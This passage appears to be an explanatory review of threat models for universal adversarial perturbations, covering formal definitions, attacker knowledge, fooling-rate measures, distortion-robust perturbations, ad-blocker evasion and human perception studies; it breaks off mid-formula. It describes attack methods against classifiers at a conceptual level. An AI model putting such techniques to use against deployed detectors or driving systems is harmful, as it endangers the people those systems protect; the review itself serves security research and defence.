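# Threat models for universal adversarial attacks: stealth and generalisation across data and models

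## What is a universal adversarial attack, and what does its threat model state?

A universal adversarial attack adds one fixed, precomputed change to many inputs to make a machine-learning model fail on most of them. Researchers call the change a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP). Most work on UAPs concerns image classifiers, though the idea has spread to audio, video, text and Wi-Fi radio signals.

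A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed list. A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers (three brightness values per pixel), each usually between 0 and 255. A perturbation v is another list of the same length. The attacker adds the two lists and gives x + v to the classifier. If v is small enough that a person would still name the object correctly, but the classifier no longer does, then x + v is an adversarial example. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to produce such examples by gradient optimisation, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

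Those attacks were per-input, so the attacker had to solve a new optimisation problem for each photograph, using the model's internals each time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single small v could work for all natural images. They tested six image networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they computed one perturbation, which changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 photographs not used to compute it, depending on the network. Those networks are long out of date, but *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes up the idea for driving systems built on models that process images and text together.

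### The formal definition

The size of a perturbation v is usually measured with a norm, a single number for the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ2 norm, ‖v‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖v‖∞, is the largest absolute entry. A limit on ‖v‖∞ caps the change to each brightness value separately, while a limit on ‖v‖₂ caps the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change some values more than others.

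Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation to either an ℓ∞ norm of 10 or an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. The images have average norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so each limit is about 4% of the average image norm. An ℓ2 norm of 2,000 moves each value by about five brightness levels if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values. The same norm also allows a perturbation that moves only about 60 values, each from one end of the scale to the other, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

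A perturbation v is then universal for a model f if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε
2. P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is the distribution of inputs, p specifies the norm, ε is the perturbation budget and 1 − δ is the required fooling rate. With δ = 0.2, the perturbation must change the network's label for at least 80% of inputs. Both conditions are needed, because the zero perturbation meets any size limit without changing a label, and an attacker without a size limit could cover every photograph with a picture of something else. More than one perturbation can meet both conditions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five for GoogLeNet, and no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

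The symbols change from paper to paper, and δ is the most likely to confuse. *AdaptGuard* (2023), on defending models that their users adapt to new data, uses δ for the required fooling rate, so its δ of 0.8 corresponds to a δ of 0.2 in the 2016 definition. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), another defence paper, δ is the perturbation. The budget was written ξ in 2016, but *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) uses ε. The survey gives 10/255 as a popular ℓ∞ value for images scaled from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to the earlier limit of 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

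The definition requires success on most inputs rather than every input because a single exception would break the stricter requirement, and no finite test could confirm that it held. A success probability can be estimated from a sample, and with 50,000 images the sampling error on a rate near 78% is under half a percentage point. Requiring every label to change could also rule out an attack that does everything the attacker wants. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations pushed most photographs towards a few "dominant" labels. In the extreme case, a perturbation that sent every input to a single label would leave the label unchanged for inputs that already had it.

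The word "universal" alone therefore doesn't specify how large the perturbation is or how often it works. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) recommends attaching both parameters to the term, giving "(ε, δ)-universal" in the notation above, but few papers have done so.

A universal attacker chooses the perturbation v before seeing the input x, whereas a per-input attacker chooses v after seeing x. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, ran an experiment that also shows how much committing to v in advance weakens an attack. They added each of 1,000 patterns of Perlin noise, a texture from computer graphics, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at an ℓ∞ budget of 16. The classifier Inception v3 got 22.3% of the photographs wrong with no attack and 73.2%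 wrong with the best single pattern. When the attacker could choose among the same 1,000 patterns for each photograph, the error rate rose by about 20 percentage points, to 93.6%.

The definition covers stealth only by limiting the size of v to at most ε. It covers generalisation across data, meaning success on inputs that were not used to compute v, because the probability is taken over the whole distribution μ rather than the attacker's sample. It does not cover transfer between models, because f is a single fixed model.

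### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

The two conditions describe a perturbation but not the attacker. An attack that works for someone with the model's parameters may be useless to someone with only a printer and access to a road sign. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) sets out the options for each, with self-driving cars in mind. It uses the term "victim model" for the model that the attacker wants to make fail.

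The first part of the attacker's goal is specificity, meaning the kind of wrong output the attacker wants. An untargeted attacker accepts any error. An attacker with a static target wants the same output for every input, such as an empty street in front of every car. A dynamic target varies with the input, as when the model should report the scene as it is but without the pedestrians. With a confusing target, the pedestrians stay in the output but move or shrink so that they seem farther away than they are. Dynamic and confusing targets suit models with structured outputs, such as semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. For a plain classifier, the attacker can aim for any wrong label or one chosen label t. In common notation, the targeted condition in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* is f(x + v) = t with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε.

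The threat model also states the perturbation's scope. A perturbation with individual scope only has to work on one image. One with contextual scope is fixed and has to work in a particular kind of situation, such as traffic on snowy or rainy days, under most angles, distances and lighting. One with universal scope has to work on a significant part of the whole data distribution. The formal definition also covers contextual scope if μ is, for example, the distribution of snowy street scenes. A claim of universality therefore applies only to the distribution μ for which it is made.

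The last goal is what Assion and colleagues call imperceptibility, in four versions:

- Norm-based: the change is so small under some ℓp norm that a person does not see it.
- Attention-based: the change may be large under a norm but is unremarkable to a person, as with a slight rotation or shift. Other measures of perceptual similarity take the norm's place.
- Output: a person who watches the model's outputs notices nothing odd, because the errors add up to a plausible traffic scene.
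- Detector: a given set of detection programs finds no irregularity in the input, the output or the model's internal activations.

Only the norm-based and attention-based versions concern what a person perceives in the input, so "stealth" is a better word for the whole list. A perturbation can also satisfy one version but fail another, for instance by staying well within a norm bound but causing errors that users notice. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary UAP makes a model misclassify samples from all classes, which users easily notice, and that a perturbation confined to certain classes would be stealthier. *AdaptGuard* treats a bounded norm as a guarantee of stealth, but that claim holds at most for the norm-based version, and whether norms track human perception is a separate question.

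*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists four goals for an attack, two of which (G2 and G3) concern stealth. G1 is success, meaning that the altered input reliably gets a wrong label. G2 is a stealthy perturbation, which even a machine detector should find hard to spot. G3 is semantic similarity, so that the altered image looks natural to the human eye. G4 is universality, meaning that one perturbation affects many inputs, with a fooling rate above a set threshold. The attacker can then handle a large database without spending time and resources on each image.

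G4 resembles the 2016 condition but differs in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues encode an image into a short list of interpretable factors, alter one factor and decode the result, rather than adding v to the pixels. For instance, thickening or thinning the strokes of a handwritten 7 can make the classifier label it a 1. Second, they define universality over images that share one label, so the μ in the formal definition covers only the 7s, not all digits. A perturbation can therefore achieve a high rate under G4 without affecting any other class.

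Knowledge is the second part of the threat model, and its basic division is between white-box access, where the attacker knows the victim's parameters in full, and black-box access, where the attacker does not. Assion and colleagues grade black-box access further:

- The attacker observes class probabilities or other scores.
- The attacker may query the model only a limited number of times, or at a limited rate.
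- The attacker gets the final label and nothing else.
- The attacker never observes any output, and has to build the perturbation without a single query.

They treat the attacker's knowledge of data separately. The attacker may have the victim's training data, or may have to collect proxy data from the same kind of environment. Anyone with a camera can collect proxy data for street scenes, so they assume that an attacker of driving systems will have at least that.

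"Black-box" covers very different situations, and authors define it differently. Co and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who can query the victim model but has no access to substitute datasets. They use "grey-box" for an attacker who has data similar to the victim's and can build a surrogate, which is a model the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the victim. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for anything between white-box and black-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the attacker sent the victim thousands of queries or none.

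An attacker's capabilities depend mainly on how the perturbation reaches the model. An attacker with access to the digital feed can set every pixel value exactly, while a physical attacker has to put an object in front of the camera. Many attackers can alter only part of the image, in which case the UAP may take the form of a patch, as *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* notes. A patch covers a small area but can change the pixels inside it by a large amount, so an ℓ∞ budget of 10 is the wrong constraint for it.

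Comparing two attackers shows how much these entries matter. The attacker in the 2016 experiments is untargeted, with universal scope and norm-based stealth. It knows the network completely, has 10,000 of the network's training images and changes pixels directly. The attacker in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* puts physical patches on roadside infrastructure and may not know which model a passing vehicle runs. Both want one pattern that works on many inputs, but the 2016 attacker's success is only weak evidence that the roadside attacker would succeed.

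### Universality and transfer

The roadside attacker needs something that the formal definition does not contain, namely success on an unknown model. Co and colleagues treat this as a separate property. They use "generalizability" as the umbrella term and split it into universality, across inputs, and transferability, across models. A perturbation can have either property without the other:

| | Works on one model | Works on several models |
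|---|---|---|
| Works on one input | input-specific | transferable |
| Works on most inputs | universal | cross-model universal |

Researchers discovered that perturbations could transfer between networks before they discovered universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recount that perturbations computed separately for individual handwritten digits had often fooled other networks on the same digits. Their own universal perturbation for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of that network's labels but only 39.2% of VGG-16's. They called perturbations that generalise fairly well across both images and networks "doubly universal".

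Suppose the attacker computes v on a surrogate f and the victim is f′. Transfer requires P( f′(x + v) ≠ f′(x) ) to be high, which the two conditions on f do not ensure. Universality and transfer are easy to confuse because both terms suggest that an attack works broadly. The 2021 survey of computer vision, for example, explains that "universal" refers to transferability across images, not models.

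The two taxonomies also classify transfer differently. Assion and colleagues treat it not as a goal but as a consequence of limited knowledge, because an attacker who cannot inspect or query the victim model has to work on a surrogate. They class the choice of surrogate as part of the attack strategy. Co and colleagues treat transfer as a property of the perturbation, alongside universality. Their classification is more useful for reading experiments because it makes transfer something to measure separately. An attacker might also want transfer for its own sake, to attack many systems at once with a single pattern.

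*Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (Wujunde, 2019) uses "universal" in a sense the table doesn't cover. It sorts attacks by goal, knowledge and scope, and claims an attack that is targeted, transferable and universal at once. Universal here means that one trained network maps any source image to an adversarial version of it. The change differs from image to image, so the attacker has to run the network on each input, whereas an attacker with a single pattern v only has to add it.

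### Universal attacks in the NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. It uses "goal" for the security property that the attacker violates: availability, integrity or privacy. Evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a model already in use, count as integrity violations, and these include "universal evasion attacks". The taxonomy describes universal evasion attacks as a form of functional attack, which the attacker optimises for a set of data in a domain rather than for each data point. The attacker needs control over the data that the deployed model receives. Assion and colleagues classify scope and stealth as goals. Neither is a dimension of the NIST scheme, although the taxonomy mentions that evasion attacks often remain stealthy.

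Universal attacks are listed under white-box evasion. Transferability has its own section, though the paragraph on universal attacks also mentions that the perturbations generalise across network architectures. The white-box label fits how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations, with full access to the network. It fits less well with how an attacker would use one, since adding a finished v to an input takes no knowledge of the model. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), a robustness study of systems that recognise people and their activities from Wi-Fi signals, instead describes UAPs as "a stronger black-box setting". Co and colleagues had shown in 2018 that noise patterns generated without access to any model can act as UAPs. Whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on the particular attacker's access to the model, so a threat model has to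 state that access separately for computing v and for using it.

The NIST report records one case outside laboratory work on images. Researchers, rather than criminals, demonstrated a universal evasion attack against the malware detector of the security firm Cylance.

### Measures of success

The natural measure for condition 2 is the fooling ratio, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds v. It doesn't require true labels, because it only compares the model's predictions with and without v. Other papers use different measures, and an invented example shows how much the results can differ.

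Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attacker adds one perturbation to all of them, and 780 labels change. Of these, 700 go from correct to wrong, 10 go from wrong to correct, and 70 go from one wrong label to another. After the attack, 900 − 700 + 10 = 210 images have the correct label. 400 images have the label the attacker wanted.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
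| Fooling ratio | 780 changed labels out of 1,000 | 78% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 210 correct labels out of 1,000 | 21%, down from 90% |
| Error rate after the attack | 790 wrong labels out of 1,000 | 79% |
| Errors among images once correct | 700 out of 900 | 77.8% |
| Targeted success rate | 400 images with the chosen label out of 1,000 | 40% |

All five results describe one perturbation, one model and one set of images. An author could truthfully report 79%, or 40%.

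The 78% and 79% are close only by coincidence. The fooling ratio counts the 10 images that the attack corrected as successes, while the error rate counts 20 images that the model already misclassified and whose labels the attack did not change. The two measures can differ in either direction by as much as the model's error rate before the attack. This difference is negligible for a model that is nearly always right, but many published experiments use models with substantial error rates. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) reports error rates. So do Co and colleagues, under the name "universal evasion rate", for classifiers that were wrong on 20% to 29% of unaltered images. On their Inception v3, a perturbation of zero would have an error rate of 22.3% and a fooling ratio of 0%. Their best Perlin pattern, with an error rate of 73.2%, could have a fooling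 ratio anywhere from about 51% to about 95%.

A high error rate is a poor guide to targeted success. Two of the noise patterns that Co and colleagues tested on Inception v3 had nearly equal evasion rates, 61.8% and 58.9%. Under the stronger pattern, the most common wrong label was "window screen", which took 37.8% of the evaded images, or about 23% of all images. Under the other, it was "quilt", with 6.0% of the evaded images, or under 4% of all images. The stronger pattern would therefore be much more useful to an attacker targeting "window screen". Zhang and colleagues define the targeted rate as the share of perturbed inputs that receive label t, which includes any that would have received t anyway. This inflates the rate by about 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 balanced classes, but with two, a perturbation that does nothing scores around 50%.

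Results that use the same measure are still not comparable if the budgets differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and Co and colleagues used 16, so Co and colleagues could change each pixel value by up to 60% more. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid these problems in their comparison of methods. They list only fooling ratios, network by network, and separate methods that use the original ImageNet training data from those that don't. Among methods that use that data, the fooling ratio for VGG-16 rose from 78.3% with the 2016 algorithm to 97.4% with one from 2021. That rise can be read as progress, but the difference between 73.2% and 78.3% cannot, because those figures come from two papers with different measures.

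Budgets are even harder to convert across kinds of data. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* sets its budget as a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. On the usual definition, this means the signal has ten times the power of the perturbation, so the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is about 32% of the signal's. The 4% used in the original image experiments corresponds to about 28 decibels. The Wi-Fi attacker therefore had roughly eight times the relative budget, in a medium that nobody looks at. For activity recognition on one benchmark, the mean attack success rate was 44.7%, the average of 59.1% for unconstrained perturbations and 30.3% for perturbations under realism constraints. On the same benchmark and at the same budget, the mean for identifying people was 0.4%.

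## When does an attacker need one perturbation for many inputs?

Choosing v before seeing the input makes an attack weaker, as the Perlin noise experiment showed. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, accept that even an optimised UAP is less effective than a perturbation of equal norm computed for the particular input. An attacker who can open each image, run an optimiser on it and save the result therefore has little reason to use a UAP. UAPs are more useful to attackers who cannot do this, or who would have to do it too many times.

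Some attackers need one perturbation for many inputs because they cannot see the inputs in advance. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens doesn't know what the camera will film next week. Others don't have time to compute a perturbation for each input. To attack a radio receiver that way, the attacker would have to pick up the signal, compute the perturbation and transmit it before the receiver had finished with the signal, whereas a UAP is computed beforehand.

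In web advertising, there are too many combinations of page and ad to compute a separate perturbation for each. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) attacks ad-blockers that look for advertisements in a screenshot of the whole page. The publisher controls the page and an ad network controls the ads, and neither knows exactly what the other will show. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used 200 screenshots of news sites to compute one nearly transparent mask of 20 kilobytes, which a publisher can tile over any page. The mask hid every ad on 20 test pages from a detector that they had trained to imitate Sentinel, a project of the ad-blocker Adblock Plus. With only 20 test pages, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

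The ad network had a harder task because it could perturb only its own ads. A single perturbation for all ads on all sites was hard to find because the detector relied on page layout. When Tramèr and colleagues narrowed the distribution μ to the sports pages of one broadcaster, a single perturbation worked on every ad.

### An objective for signals that change on the way

Xu and Singh assume that a practical attacker does not know the inputs in advance, can only add a signal to them, and cannot control what happens to that signal on its way to the model. For example, weather can change the contrast of a sticker on a lens, and noise in the transmission channel can change a sound.

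These assumptions lead directly to an objective. Because the attacker doesn't know x, the perturbation has to work on average over μ. Because the attacker can only add a signal, the model receives x plus something, which excludes attacks that repaint or rebuild the object in front of the camera. Because the signal changes on the way, that something is τ(v) rather than v, where τ is a random distortion from a set T, such as all rotations of up to 20 degrees. The attacker looks for the v that maximises

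P( f(x + τ(v)) ≠ f(x) ), for x drawn from μ and τ drawn from T,

subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε. If the only distortion in T is "no change", this is the ordinary UAP objective. Earlier work on printed adversarial objects had averaged over distortions for one known object, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had averaged over inputs without distortions. Averaging over both is harder, since the same v has to work for most pairs of image and distortion.

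To measure the result, Xu and Singh sample many distorted copies τ(v) and check whether each is still a UAP, meaning that its fooling ratio exceeds 1 − δ. They set 1 − δ to 60% in their main experiments. The robust success rate is the share of copies that pass. A rate of 0% means that no copy fooled more than 60% of the images, although each may have fooled some.

Xu and Singh's algorithm works through the training images in batches. For each batch, it draws random distortions and estimates the robust success rate. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm adjusts v to increase the classifier's average loss over all pairs of image and distortion, scales v back to the budget, and repeats until the estimate is high enough. A standard probability bound sets the number of distortions. With n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²) independent draws, the estimate lies within ψ of its true value with probability at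 least 1 − φ. Setting both ψ and φ to 0.05 gives 738 draws. The guarantee requires distortions with a well-defined probability density, such as uniform noise. Xu and Singh do not claim it for rotations, shifts and the other distortions that make up most of their tests.

### What distortion does to a UAP

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 classifier, with an ℓ2 budget scaled from the one in the 2016 paper. Xu and Singh trained each robust UAP on the same kind of distortion they tested it on, except in the first row of the table below.

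| Distortion of v | Mean fooling ratio, ordinary UAP | Mean fooling ratio, robust UAP | Robust success rate, ordinary UAP | Robust success rate, robust UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 91.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Shift of up to 2 pixels each way | 52.6% | 85.4% | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Rotation of up to 20 degrees | 16.3% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Rotation, shift, shear, scaling and brightness/contrast together | 13.6% | 75.3% | 0.0% | 86.4% |

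A shift of at most two pixels removes almost half of the ordinary UAP's effect. The robust UAP in the first row, which Xu and Singh trained on the combined distortions, is about four percentage points less effective than the ordinary UAP without distortion, but over 60 points more effective when all five distortions apply.

Most of that gain comes from the objective rather than the algorithm. Plain gradient descent on the same objective had a robust success rate of 63.1% on the combined distortions. The full algorithm reached 86.4% but took almost four times as long. With equal computing time it reached 72.0%, about nine points above gradient descent, whose results had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over ten runs. The full algorithm does have some advantage, because gradient descent levelled off at about 65% when it ran for longer.

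An attacker may not know which distortions to expect. A UAP trained only on simulated fog had a robust success rate of 95.2% under fog but 3.9% under JPEG compression. Xu and Singh therefore also trained a UAP on random mixtures of basic spectral, spatial and colour changes. Its rate was 78.8% under fog and 73.3% under JPEG compression, and its lowest rate under any distortion they tested was 58.3%.

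The only test outside software was a radio attack on FIRE, a system that lets a mobile base station predict the channel to a phone without feedback from the phone. The attacker knew FIRE's model but had no live access to the station or the phone, and transmitted the perturbation from a single antenna. The robust UAP lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted channel by a median of 4.06 decibels, to about 39% of its original value. An ordinary UAP did little better than random noise, lowering the ratio by 1.91 decibels compared with 1.84 for noise, which left about 65% in both cases. However, the robust UAP had a mean fooling ratio of under 8% on small-image classifiers with strong defences against per-input attacks.

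### Does the perturbation have to be small?

None of these reasons for using a single v explains why v should be hard to see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that an attacker could plausibly attack only with a change that people cannot distinguish from the original. They found none. They did find realistic attackers under every looser constraint that they considered:

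| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

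Gilmer and colleagues add that attackers often have simpler options. To make self-driving cars miss a stop sign, an attacker can knock it over or put a bag over it, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera may only cause a person to review the photograph, whereas a clear spray that overexposes the plate makes it unreadable to the reviewer too. They grant that subtlety can make an attack deniable or delay its detection. But an attacker whose subtle attack fails can switch to a more visible one, so a defence that stops only subtle attacks achieves little. They illustrated this on the then-leading defence against small ℓ∞ changes to handwritten digits. Drawing a line at random across the digit, without access to the model's parameters, produced an error after a median of six queries.

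The objection applies to the budget ε, not to the required fooling rate 1 − δ. Several of the simpler options are universal in the everyday sense, because a bag over a stop sign affects every passing car and the spray affects every photograph of the plate. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, gives a partly different view in it, arguing that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, shared between models and highly repeatable. A UAP causes repeatable errors by construction, which is a reason to care about it even if nobody needs it to be invisible.

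In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) agree with the critics that there is little reason to require small perturbations in security. People can notice a large perturbation, but in most deployments nobody checks what the model receives. They keep the requirement for the study of robustness, where small changes come from worn sensors or shifting data rather than an attacker.

The most direct reply is ad-blocking, which Tramèr and colleagues call a perfect example of the threat model that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. An ad network has to get a particular ad past the blocker and cannot keep trying different ads until one gets through. Users should not notice any change to the ad. The network also has white-box access, because the ad-blocker runs in the browser, where anyone can inspect it.

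The reply is strong on the fixed starting point and access to the model, but weaker on indistinguishability, because visitors never see the unaltered page to compare with. A faint but visible texture might work just as well if it looked like part of the design. The publisher also had a simpler option at the time. Facebook was already evading the ad-blocker uBlock Origin by scrambling the page code behind its "Sponsored" label, a change visitors also could not see. The publisher needs to perturb pixels only when the ad-blocker classifies the rendered page instead of reading its code.

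### Stickers, sound and upload filters

An attacker who puts a sticker on a camera lens needs a universal perturbation, because they touch the camera once and the pattern has to work on whatever it films afterwards. They could also cover the lens with tape, so a sticker is better only if they want the camera to seem to work or want to cause a particular error. Xu and Singh cite an earlier sticker, a small grid of dots, that made a classifier mistake one chosen class for another. Xu and Singh could not test their own method this way because they lacked the equipment to print high-resolution transparent stickers, so their evidence on distorted stickers comes from simulation.

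Sound played over the air also has to mix with speech that the attacker has not yet heard, but it rarely has to be inaudible. Another attack that Xu and Singh cite used clearly audible guitar music to stop a voice assistant from recognising its wake word. Gilmer and colleagues point out that secrecy matters for hidden commands only if someone is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

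The case for a universal perturbation is weakest when the attacker filters files before uploading them. The uploader has each file and enough time to compute a perturbation for it. A UAP saves work for someone who uploads thousands of files, or who gives the filter to people without the skill to run an optimiser. Even then, the perturbation need not be small. Pirates who stream copyrighted video crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. The pirate applies the same crop to every frame, so the example supports universality but undermines the assumption of a small perturbation budget.

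Distortion also works differently for uploads. A website that resizes or compresses a file changes the image and the perturbation together, so the model receives τ(x + v) rather than x + τ(v). When Xu and Singh tested this with their combined distortions, the ordinary UAP had a success rate of 75.6%, compared with a mean of 13.6% when only the perturbation was distorted. Some of those successes may come from the distortion alone, because Inception v3 also makes mistakes on distorted photographs without a perturbation. The robust UAP had a success rate of 91.7%, a much smaller advantage than when only the perturbation was distorted.

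Some uploaders don't know the model's full input. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a Facebook user could post a perturbed picture that made a screenshot-based ad-blocker hide another user's post. The attacker edits only the picture, but the model's input is a screenshot of the whole page.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used evasion tricks known for decades.

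Both findings rest on evidence that can miss attacks. An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed, so stealthy attacks are the most likely to be missing. A well-optimised perturbation could also leave a detector confident in the wrong answer, and the page would then not be among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

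Their explanation is that an attacker takes the easiest route to the goal. In a 2021 contest to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams needed 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A deployed system also contains more than one model. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, the first of which exist to block attacks at scale, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Computing time probably doesn't deter attackers from using UAPs, since the slowest method Xu and Singh tested took about two hours on a desktop computer. The need for expertise and access to a suitable model are likely to be bigger obstacles.

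Recent papers repeat the claim about gradients but add little field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that detect network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and others to say that there is no confirmed case of an intruder using gradients. It describes "blind" perturbations, which require neither knowledge of the model nor queries, as the most practical attacks. An attacker can prepare these in advance, like a UAP, but without the optimisation. Because of this claim, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best instead of following gradients. That attacker is also an assumption, and the researchers did not observe one in practice.

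## When do people fail to notice the perturbation?

An ad network that wants to get an advertisement past a blocker without putting off visitors needs a change that people don't notice. How large that change can be depends on the picture, the pattern and the viewer, but papers on adversarial examples usually replace these factors with a single number, the perturbation budget ε.

### How imperceptibility became a norm budget

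Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation to 10 in the ℓ∞ norm or 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm to keep it much smaller than the image, and called it "quasi-imperceptible". To support this, they published twelve perturbed photographs, eight from ImageNet and four taken with a mobile phone.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets differ a good deal, although both are about 4% of the average image norm. The ℓ∞ budget permits a perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 10. Its ℓ2 norm is 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is almost twice the ℓ2 budget. The percentage also means little for the ℓ∞ norm, which is just the highest value in the image, so a night sky with one white star has the same ℓ∞ norm as a snowfield.

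The choice of budget also affected success, but neither budget was consistently better. The ℓ∞ perturbation had the higher fooling ratio on the network CaffeNet (93.3%, compared with 85.6% for ℓ2), while the ℓ2 perturbation had the higher ratio on VGG-16 (90.3%, compared with 78.3% for ℓ∞).

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of an attack with a norm of the pixel changes. About half of those 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

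The norm of a perturbation can be a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but has a large norm, because it changes nearly every pixel. Removing an important edge can have a small norm and still change what a person sees. A norm gives every pixel the same weight, whereas people pay more attention to edges and to the main object. These examples do not show how inaccurate norms are for the noise-like patterns that attackers use.

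### What people noticed

Sen and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind norm budgets, which is that for some fixed p, each photograph has a threshold r such that a typical person notices a perturbation v exactly when ‖v‖ₚ ≥ r. The threshold may differ between photographs, but the assumption implies that every kind of change to the same photograph becomes noticeable at the same norm.

The experiment applied each of ten kinds of change to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Two of the ten changes came from standard per-input attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the gradient, and projected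 gradient descent (PGD), which takes many.

| Photograph | Norm | Kind of change | Median norm when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | ℓ∞ | Central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | ℓ∞ | Central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
| Macaw | ℓ2 | PGD noise | about 1,049 |
| Macaw | ℓ2 | Every value moved towards mid-grey | about 4,402 |
| Panda | ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | 96 random pixels | 8,928 |
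| Panda | ℓ1 | FGSM noise | 1,068,581 |

The two figures for each photograph should be about equal, but they differ by a factor of three for the cat, four for the macaw and over a hundred for the panda.

These comparisons rule out three norms, and another rules out the rest. If a change moves s values by a levels each, its p-norm is a × s^(1/p). If that norm determined when people notice a change, two changes with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can explain this difference, because no p-norm depends on where the changed values are.

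Of the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm came closest to matching what people noticed, though with considerable variation. A norm may therefore be a reasonable choice for an attacker who needs a simple formula.

The measurements also provide a rough check on the usual universal budgets. The macaw photograph had 268,203 values, so an ℓ2 norm of 1,049 is a root-mean-square change of about two brightness levels per value. The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda at about four levels, calculated the same way. The ℓ2 budget of 2,000 allows about five levels per value on the smaller images that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, and the ℓ∞ budget allows ten. Someone comparing the perturbed picture with the original would probably notice many UAPs at these budgets.

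That comparison is limited because universal patterns look different from per-input noise and three photographs are a small sample. The participants also saw the original first and could return to it at any time, which makes small changes easier to spot. A moderator or website visitor usually sees only the perturbed version.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers who distrust norms often report the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead. SSIM comes from the study of image compression, and compares two images in brightness, contrast and local structure. For an image x and its altered version x′ = x + v, it is the product of three factors:

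SSIM(x, x′) = (2mm′ + k₁)/(m² + m′² + k₁) × (2ss′ + k₂)/(s² + s′² + k₂) × (c + k₃)/(ss′ + k₃)

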